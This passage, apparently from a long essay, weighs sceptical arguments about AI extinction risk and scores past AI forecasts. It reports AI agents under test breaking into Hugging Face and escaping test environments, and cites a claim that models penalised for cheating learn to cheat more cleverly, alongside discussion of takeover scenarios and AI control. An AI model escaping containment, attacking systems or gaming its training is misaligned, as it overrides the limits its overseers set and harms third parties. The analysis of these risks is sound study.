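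LeCun could fairly answer that faulty training is an engineering fault too, but then the phrase "engineering problem" covers every possible failure and gives no idea of how hard the problem is. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots with human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks it is very hard. In the lectures collected in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. He thinks the July incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The exceptions he notes are large: the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over.

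Narayanan and Kapoor say that known methods would have prevented the break-in, which supports LeCun. But they deny that control is a solved problem, because the methods will have to improve as fast as the agents do. Although Gary Marcus is also sceptical about extinction, he concluded in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that companies should slow down or pause until their security is in order.

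The assumption that companies will act in time has fared worst. In 2023 LeCun wrote on Twitter that, at worst, nobody would find a way to make advanced AI safe, and so nobody would deploy it. But the July break-in happened during testing, and OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved. Two employees had already warned OpenAI's executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Marcus (2026) relays this exchange from the *New York Times* in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they too had been overconfident that companies would take basic precautions.

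LeCun's comparison with jet aircraft is the best answer available to him, since engineering did make aviation very safe. But aviation also has independent investigators who examine crashes and regulators who can ground a type of aircraft. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made a similar point when he resigned, writing that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). If AI safety resembles aircraft safety, that is a reason for outside oversight as well as for calm.

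Companies could test LeCun's view by isolating their agents with existing methods. He will have been right about the cause if incidents then become rare even as the agents improve, and wrong if more capable agents keep escaping from well-built test environments.

### Warnings as marketing

Some sceptics argue that executives warn of extinction in order to sell software. If they are right, that is a reason to distrust the executives, but it doesn't discredit evidence from anyone else. AI might still be dangerous even if every executive who gives this warning is lying.

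The claim that warnings about AI risk are marketing can be true or false, and it makes predictions. If it is true, the warnings should do AI companies little harm and come mainly from people with something to sell. They should also be aimed at customers or investors, so people should rarely make them in private.

The newsletter Big Technology argues that, as marketing, the warnings would be "a massive failure", because they have encouraged politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies need to grow fast enough to justify their valuations. Common Dreams reports that a Democratic congresswoman called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development. But Anthropic's share sale went ahead that month, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #195*. Nobody knows what investors would have paid if the company's staff had kept quiet, so the cost of the warnings is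 hard to measure.

Many warnings come from people who seem to have little to gain from sales. Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10–20%, left Google in 2023. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the American government to help limit the speed of development, which would do little to help their employers' sales. Coxon has pledged to donate his equity. Big Technology points out that critics of the industry can get book deals, podcast appearances and jobs with campaign groups, so whistleblowers may also benefit from their warnings. But the slogan is about a different motive, held by different people.

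The complaints that the two OpenAI employees emailed to executives show that some staff raise alarms without customers as their audience. The emails concerned security and monitoring, so they are not evidence that anyone privately expects extinction. The reply suggests that the executives were less worried than the employees, as a cynic would expect.

A better version of the marketing claim concerns how companies describe their failures. In its statement on the break-in, OpenAI blamed missing safeguards but also called the agents "highly capable". Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that journalists who panicked were accepting the industry's own account of how powerful its agents are. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* doubts that any marketing benefit could outweigh the harm to a company of admitting that its product is out of control. (Its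 author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Higgins has a good reason to check companies' claims about capability against outside evidence, which in this case included the victim's own count of what the agents did.

Internal documents could settle the question of motive. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release theirs, which showed what executives knew while they denied the harm of smoking. Similar records from OpenAI or Anthropic might show whether anyone planned the warnings as publicity.

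### Distraction from present harms

Legislators, reporters and charities have limited time and money, and extinction is more gripping than a faulty algorithm that denies someone a loan. Talk of extinction may therefore draw attention away from people whom AI is already harming. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this causal claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

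Three online experiments in the United States and Britain involved a total of 10,800 participants. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which prevented them from choosing the analysis that gave the most striking result. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various dangers.

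People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were also already much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. The experiments included so many people that if reading about catastrophe substantially distracted them from immediate harms, the effect should have been visible.

A defender of the argument can reply that although a person can worry about two things at once, a parliamentary committee can hold only one hearing at a time. Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals felt shortly after reading headlines, so their results don't apply to institutions or to the effect of years of coverage. To test the argument for institutions, someone could count the hearings, grants and regulators' staff devoted to each kind of harm before and after the 2023 extinction statement.

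Even with a fixed budget, spending on one danger would not always leave less for the other. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy point out that many technical problems matter for both current and future systems. Secure testing, for example, would have protected Hugging Face in July and would be needed even more with stronger agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more specific argument about priorities than the general complaint about distraction, because they explain why preparing for superintelligence now would be wasted effort. As the legal review site Jotwell summarises it, any such preparation will turn out to have been aimed at the wrong target. The argument is most convincing when applied to detailed rules about machines that nobody has yet designed, and much less so for measures such as incident investigations, which are useful whatever comes next. Jotwell adds that the two men oppose only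 what they see as overly aggressive safety laws, such as the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### Guesswork and insurance

Big Technology calls the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable", and says that attaching a percentage to a guess only makes it look like mathematics. Much of this is right, because nobody has a set of similar past cases from which to calculate a frequency, or a tested model of how AI might cause extinction. People also base their estimates on different assumptions. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, but he hopes they will do better. His estimate can't be compared directly with one that already allows for precautions.

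The policy implications are less obvious. Homeowners who buy fire insurance rarely know the chance of a fire. They only need to know that it is high enough to justify the price. Suppose a precaution costs *C*, a catastrophe would cost *L*, and the precaution would remove a fraction *r* of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the expected saving is *p* × *r* × *L*, so the precaution is worth buying when *p* is greater than *C*/(*rL*). In the following invented examples, a catastrophe costs 1,000 units.

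| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth buying if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection of tests | 1 | 20% | 0.5% |
| Strict security rules | 20 | 50% | 4% |
| A long worldwide pause | 200 | 80% | 25% |

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy point out that "hard to predict" is not the same as "impossible to prepare for". A government that cannot tell whether the risk is 1% or 40% should still pay for the inspections. The pause is harder to decide on, because that decision depends on the size of the risk, which everyone is guessing. The argument from guesswork is therefore a good objection to drastic measures that rest on a particular estimate, but not to cheap precautions.

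Someone who warns of AI risk may answer that extinction would be far worse than 1,000 units. If the loss were a million units, even the pause would be worthwhile for a risk above 0.025%. But a large enough assumed loss can justify any sacrifice to prevent any imaginable disaster, including disasters that the sacrifice itself might cause. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They recommend reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient, which would help in either case.

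Although no single observation will reveal the probability of extinction, researchers can make guesses about it less arbitrary by agreeing in advance which events should raise or lower them. For example, they might agree to raise their estimates if agents escape from test environments that independent experts had judged secure.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* is one of the few sceptical works that offer a full alternative to the view of those who warn about AI risk. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

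The central step in the argument is to separate three processes that happen at different speeds: researchers develop AI methods, companies turn them into applications, and people and organisations adopt those applications. Even if methods improve very quickly, adoption depends on training, habits, law and trust, so the largest effects on society will take decades, which will give institutions time to notice problems and respond. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats are a valid worry, but that many bottlenecks lie between an AI's capability and its effects, good or bad.

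The main reply is that a gradual impact does not show that AI is continuous with earlier inventions. The blogger oliviahelens makes this objection in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. The July break-in supports her to some extent, because OpenAI's unreleased model affected another company without any hospital or law firm having to adopt it. Slow adoption delays the harm that people do by using a technology, but gives less protection against what a system does while its makers are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor now accept that they paid too little attention to the testing stage.

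Others object to the word "normal". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, notes that Narayanan seems to expect company heads to hand most or all of their big decisions to AI. If that is normal, it is hard to imagine what would not be. Narayanan does give an example in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference speech, where he says that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example because AI systems start improving themselves.

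Narayanan and Kapoor also think the July incident confirmed their prediction that signs of trouble will appear while the harm is still small. The rogue agents became notorious when they were far from causing serious harm and were "incompetent at hiding their traces". This is reasonable evidence, but it has the same flaw as LeCun's list of false alarms. Agents that hid their traces well would be missing from the record, so known incidents will tend to involve clumsy agents.

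### Whether self-improvement would run away

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that once AI can design better AI, each generation will produce a more capable successor, until machines are vastly more intelligent than people. His central objection is that this relies on an implausible assumption that improvements don't get much harder to find.

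Whether self-improving AI leads to runaway growth depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, the fiftieth will be 117 times as capable as the original. But if each gain is only nine-tenths of the previous one (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), the fiftieth will be about 2.6 times as capable, and no later generation will reach 2.7 times.

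Thorstad thinks diminishing gains are more likely, because good ideas generally become harder to find. He cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He adds that when one part of a process speeds up, another part usually holds it back, and that physics sets limits. Computing power has also grown exponentially, while performance at tasks such as chess has improved only linearly.

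The usual reply is that AI could supply the extra researchers. Chip density doubled roughly 20 times over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, and each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. If every doubling in computing power also doubled the amount of research that AI could do, the supply of research would grow much faster than the amount needed. Thorstad's evidence about chess is also ambiguous, because chess ratings are a kind of logarithmic scale, on which each 400-point rise multiplies a player's expected odds by ten.

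His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. A million artificial researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to make chips. AI companies could provide better evidence by showing whether having AI do more of their research speeds up progress or only produces more research. Big Technology rightly describes full self-improvement as a research goal, not an inevitability.

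Even if Thorstad's conclusion is correct, it doesn't rule out catastrophe. Christiano's scenario involves billions of AI agents that think faster than people and are better at almost everything. These agents would not need to be a thousand times cleverer than anyone, so a modest acceleration might be enough.

### Holes in the case for extinction

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, may be the most useful list of objections. Grace first set out the argument that superhuman AI systems, if people build them, will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad by human standards, and that if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. She then looked for weaknesses in each part.

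The case for AI risk has a gap concerning how close an AI's values must be to ours. People who warn of the risk often say that a small error could be disastrous. Grace pointed out that AI can generate convincing human faces, without leaving out the nose, although nobody wrote down the rules for a face. Perhaps it can learn human values in the same way, closely enough that the remaining errors don't matter.

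The main reply to Grace's objection is that an image generator produces typical faces, whereas an agent with a goal looks for whatever scores highest, which may be an unusual solution. A slightly wrong measure does the most damage when the solution is unusual. A school that wants better exam results may teach better, but the best results might come from expelling the weaker pupils. The objection is therefore strongest for AI systems that imitate what people do and weakest for those that search hard for the best way to reach a target, as in the break-in at Hugging Face.

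Her most interesting objection is that the basic argument would also apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and they can do things no individual could. If the argument were sound as it stands, corporations should already have destroyed everything people value. They haven't, so the argument must be missing something.

People who warn about AI risk can reply that corporations consist of human beings, who need food and air, get tired, leak secrets and refuse orders. This is a good answer, but it makes the argument for danger depend on specific differences between AI systems and corporations, such as whether AI systems could act without human help. Researchers can study those differences one at a time. Grace called her list a set of holes in the argument. A hole may mean that the conclusion is false or only that nobody has yet supported it properly.

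### Marks of a stronger argument

Grace's post, Thorstad's article and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay are longer than a quotation from LeCun, but length is not what makes them better. A non-expert can look for four things that they do and most slogans don't:

- They state the opposing case in a form that its supporters would accept.
- They say which premise of that case they reject.
- They could turn out to be wrong, and a reader can tell what would show it.
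- Their reasoning does not also prove something absurd.

*AI as Normal Technology* does well on the middle two, since it rejects the idea that fast progress in the laboratory means fast change in the wider world, and Narayanan has said what would make him abandon the framework. It describes its opponents less well, because many people who warn about AI risk would not accept that they treat AI as "akin to a separate species". It also uses "normal" loosely enough to cover most futures. Still, its authors have published a list of what they got wrong, which few people on either side have done.

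Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes a much weaker argument. It argues that the case for extinction is easy to neutralise if one replaces "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and notices how much more plausible it sounds, since AI might help to make vaccines or deflect an asteroid. But a technology can both save lives and threaten them, so the substitution doesn't identify a faulty premise. One could dismiss the danger of nuclear weapons in the same way, since a warhead might also deflect an asteroid. The essay makes a better, separate point that slowing AI down has costs, and it accepts that AI can be dangerous and needs regulation.

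People who warn of AI risk also make weak arguments. Some sceptics say that AI could cause extinction only if every step in a series went wrong. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that this is "incorrect", because AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated. They quote the objection fairly but do not say which step they think is more likely to go wrong than sceptics suppose. They also move from extinction to harm in general, although a technology can be harmful and become more sophisticated without threatening extinction, as cars have.

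A better reply would have been to accept the chain and calculate the probability it implies. If extinction required six steps, each with a 60% chance once the earlier ones had happened, its probability would be 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%. That is close to the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, so the sceptics' reasoning can lead to a number that many people would find alarming. If there were three separate routes of this kind, the chance that at least one led to extinction would be about 13%. It would be lower if the routes shared some steps, since a safeguard at a shared step could block all three.

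## The record of past predictions

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence, but many predictions are too vague to score. To score one, a reader needs a date, a probability and a test that both sides accept. Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* quotes Elon Musk's guess in April 2024 that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Musk gave a date, but "probably" could mean 55% or 95%, and he didn't explain how to compare an AI system with a person. *2025 in AI predictions*, which scored many people's forecasts for that year, called a similar remark by Musk "mostly false" and added that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. Aidan McLau's forecast was much easier to score. He gave a 60% chance that an "o-series" model from OpenAI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous unsolved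 problems in mathematics, during 2025, but none did.

The *Brier score* measures how far a forecast was from what happened. It is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. McLau's forecast scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

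Squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome penalises confident mistakes heavily and removes any reward for exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but a worse score of 0.25 by claiming to be 90% sure.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts on various global dangers to answer 172 forecasting questions. They debated for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group changed the other's mind much.

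By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, for a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, where lower is better. The experts had given it 8.6%, for a score of 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

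Three other AI questions turned out similarly. The last column shows how much more probability the experts gave to the actual result than the superforecasters did.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
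| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

These ratios are likelihood ratios, which can be multiplied together only if the results are independent. All four results depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but the true ratio is probably nearer single figures.

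The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. The experts expected faster change in both fields, so they were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

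Individual forecasters in both groups beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. A prediction that next year will resemble this year is therefore hard to beat, and the record of anyone who claims to predict well should be compared with it.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether accurate forecasters held different views about extinction, and found that the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. However, the accuracy scores appear to combine subjects as different as hydrogen prices and mathematics competitions, so they may hide a link between skill at forecasting AI and beliefs about its dangers. In 2026 the Institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was substantially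 underestimating AI progress.

### What LeCun said language models could not do

LeCun's best-known predictions are hard to score. While still at Meta, he said that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text" (quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*). He reasoned that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes as a person could read in 400,000 years. But "never" has no deadline, and people disagree about what human-level intelligence means. Companies also train their models on images and sound, so LeCun could say that any success was not due to text alone.

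In March 2024 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI systems could not learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or learn to clear a table and load a dishwasher, as a ten-year-old can. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* reproduces the passage. He was describing the systems of the time, so a robot that learned to load a dishwasher in 2028 would not prove him wrong. It would only show that the limitation was temporary, and he has always thought a different kind of AI might overcome it.

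LeCun also deserves credit for identifying an important and successful approach. In *Yann LeCun*, an earlier interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called training machines to fill in missing parts of text or video "our best shot" at advanced AI. Language models learn in a similar way, by predicting text. But he had worked on video prediction for at least ten years, and in LeCun and Manyika (2026) he said he had not expected the method to succeed mainly with language. His surprise is a reason to give less weight to his intuitions about the limits of text, but not to his knowledge of how the models learn.

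### Marcus's yearly predictions

Gary Marcus publishes predictions each year and scores them himself. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025), he judged all seven of his main predictions for 2024 to be "pretty much right on the money". He noted one possible exception, because OpenAI had announced its o3 model in December but not released it. He had also expected AI companies to struggle to raise money, and admitted that he was "flat out wrong about investors".

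Marcus's list for 2025 contained 17 predictions made with high confidence, six with medium confidence and two with low confidence. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. If "high confidence" meant 95%, he should have expected to get about 16 right.

The score is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all of the 17 were predictions that something would continue or would not happen. Marcus predicted, for example, that copyright lawsuits would continue, that chatbots would keep making things up, and that the United States would still have little regulation of AI. Anyone who assumed that nothing would change would have made most of the same predictions. A reader of Marcus's newsletter made fun of how little some of them ruled out by rewriting them as an enthusiast would. The prediction of no AGI in 2025 became "AGI could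 arrive as soon as 2026!"

Marcus can reply that famous people were predicting the opposite. He offered to bet against Musk's claim about the end of 2025, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Predicting no change is useful when many people expect a revolution, and Marcus was right on this question.

His count also leaves out the predictions he was less sure of. One was that 2025 "could well be the year" when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. OpenAI's valuation instead rose from $300 billion in the spring to $500 billion in October.

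A better forecaster can have a lower success rate. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Its success rate of 48% is about half of Marcus's for 2025. The two rates cannot be compared without knowing how difficult each prediction was, which is why a forecaster should give probabilities.

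### A bet with a weak sceptical claim

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, such as following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases and writing 10,000 lines of faultless code. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Judges whom both men accept will decide.

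The bet between Marcus and Brundage is much easier to score than LeCun's "never", because it has a date, a list and a procedure for settling disputes. The odds also indicate how confident Brundage is. He would direct an extra $2,000 if he won and lose control of $20,000 if he lost, so the bet favours him only if his chance of winning is above 20/22, or about 91%. The odds don't show what Marcus believes, because they favour him whenever Brundage's chance is below that. In an early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave Brundage only a 17% chance.

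Marcus could win even if AI became extremely capable. Three of the ten tasks are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help. A system that did everything else on the list would complete seven tasks, too few for Marcus to lose. The outcome may also be hard to judge. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis claimed at Anthropic in November holds up, the judges would have to decide whether it counts as Nobel-calibre and how much the mathematician contributed.

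### What the warners got right and wrong

In his list for 2025, Marcus predicted that AI would replace few if any radiologists, "contra Hinton's infamous 2016 prediction". Hinton's error is a fair point against him, but what it shows depends on why he was wrong. He may have overestimated how well software would read scans, or he may have been right about that but missed that hospitals would still need radiologists for the rest of the job, which would be a mistake about medicine rather than AI. Hinton also made the prediction years before he became known for warning about extinction, so it tests his judgement about the speed of change, not his argument that machines might escape control.

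Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later warned of catastrophe, has a better early record. In 2021 he described how AI might develop over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* jokes that "he got it all right" before listing some mistakes. He was too cautious about the pace of two events, expecting the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not come. The praise comes from someone who later wrote a forecast with him, but the dates of the two events are easy to check.

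Kokotajlo's next forecast was too fast. *AI 2027*, which he published with colleagues in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over computer programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story's first months with what happened and estimated that progress on the things they could measure was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

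AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. AI 2027 also overestimated the leading company's advantage over its rivals, predicting a lead of three to nine months when the real gap seemed to be two months at most.

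The 65% figure depends on how one combines the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo reached it by averaging over categories such as revenue and coding skill. The mean of the 15 individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, but they consider these figures less informative because seven of the 15 concern computing power. They stood to benefit from the higher figures but led with the lower one, which makes their grading more believable than most self-assessment. Both also pushed back their expected dates during 2025.

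*AI 2027* predicted that the AI agents of 2025 would be "impressive in theory" but unreliable in practice, and Marcus predicted that they would be endlessly hyped but far from reliable. Both were broadly right. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, describes an agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu. Because *AI 2027* and Marcus expected the same thing, this result doesn't help a reader choose between them, and only predictions on which they differed could do so.

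Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which a larger group of worried people made forecasts for 2025. Three-quarters of the 421 participants gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
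| Score on SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These people's predictions were too high for software and public concern, but too low for hacking and much too low for revenue. If they habitually exaggerated, most of their errors should have been too high. Those who expected AI to match people at every job by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

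### What a track record leaves out

A few predictions can show that a forecaster is badly wrong, but not which of two reasonably good forecasters is better. Suppose each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% every time while another says 60%. The first will have the better average Brier score in the long run, but only by 0.01. It would take about 340 independent questions for that lead to be twice as large as its expected random variation. Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo measured 15.

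The few predictions people remember are also a biased sample, because people repeat their opponents' most embarrassing mistakes. A sceptic can cite Hinton's failed prediction about radiologists and leave out Kokotajlo's successful one about chip controls. Someone who warns of AI risk can mock LeCun's mistakes without mentioning that he championed a kind of learning on which language models depend. The best protection is a complete list of predictions written before anyone knows the outcomes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Marcus cites for his doubts about humanoid robots, made such a list on 1 January 2018. He put dates on his predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is the seventh review.

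Scoring predictions also favours people who make few specific claims. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that detailed ones are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. *AI 2027* has many visible errors partly because it contains so many specific claims. LeCun's "never" has no visible errors, but its lack of detail is a weakness.

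A single wrong number can make a detailed model fail. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of an influential forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become, but she assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. Cotra had said she was least sure of this part, and she came third in the 2025 survey, so one large error did not make her a poor forecaster.

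Most of these predictions concern what AI can do or how much money it makes, because those are easier to measure than danger. The closest the 2025 survey came to measuring danger was a set of questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for acting independently, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. These questions were also about a company's assessment of risk, not actual harm. The part of *AI 2027* in which AI slips out of human control has not been tested.

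### Why an error about timing has limited reach

The probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is the chance that someone builds sufficiently powerful AI by then, multiplied by the chance that such AI causes a catastrophe. Errors about the pace of progress mostly affect the first number. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project put the overall probability at 0.12%. A sceptic might have reached that figure by multiplying a 40% chance of powerful AI by a 0.3% chance that it would be disastrous. If it then became certain that powerful AI would be built by 2100, this sceptic's estimate would rise only to 0.3%, still far below the concerned group's 20%.

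Timing matters more for sceptics who expect severe harm, but only in later centuries. If they underestimated the pace of AI progress, as the superforecasters did with the Olympiad, they should expect that harm sooner. Likewise, each time a language model does something LeCun thought would need a different design, he should become less confident that language models are a dead end.

A wrong date is weaker evidence against other sceptical claims. Whether executives exaggerate the danger to sell shares depends on their intentions, and whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms depends on how legislators and charities use their time and money. Someone who badly misjudged the speed of AI could still be right about both. Claims about control are a partial exception, because sceptics make predictions there too. LeCun expected companies not to deploy advanced AI that nobody could make safe,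 so his record on control should include how companies behaved before the Hugging Face break-in. Someone who is overconfident on one subject may also be overconfident on others, so a failed prediction that something would "never" happen gives readers some reason to distrust the sceptic's other confident predictions.

The same limits apply to people who warn about AI risk. If *AI 2027* is running late, its authors are somewhat less credible on dates, but the delay does not affect their argument that superintelligent AI would be hard to control. Marcus correctly predicted that chatbots would still make things up in 2025, but that is little help in judging whether a much better system could be dangerous.

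Other people's failed forecasts strengthen the argument from method, that probabilities of extinction are guesswork. A sceptic who makes this argument can reasonably cite the superforecasters' mistaken estimate of 2.3% for the Olympiad, but that error counts against low estimates of extinction risk as much as high ones.
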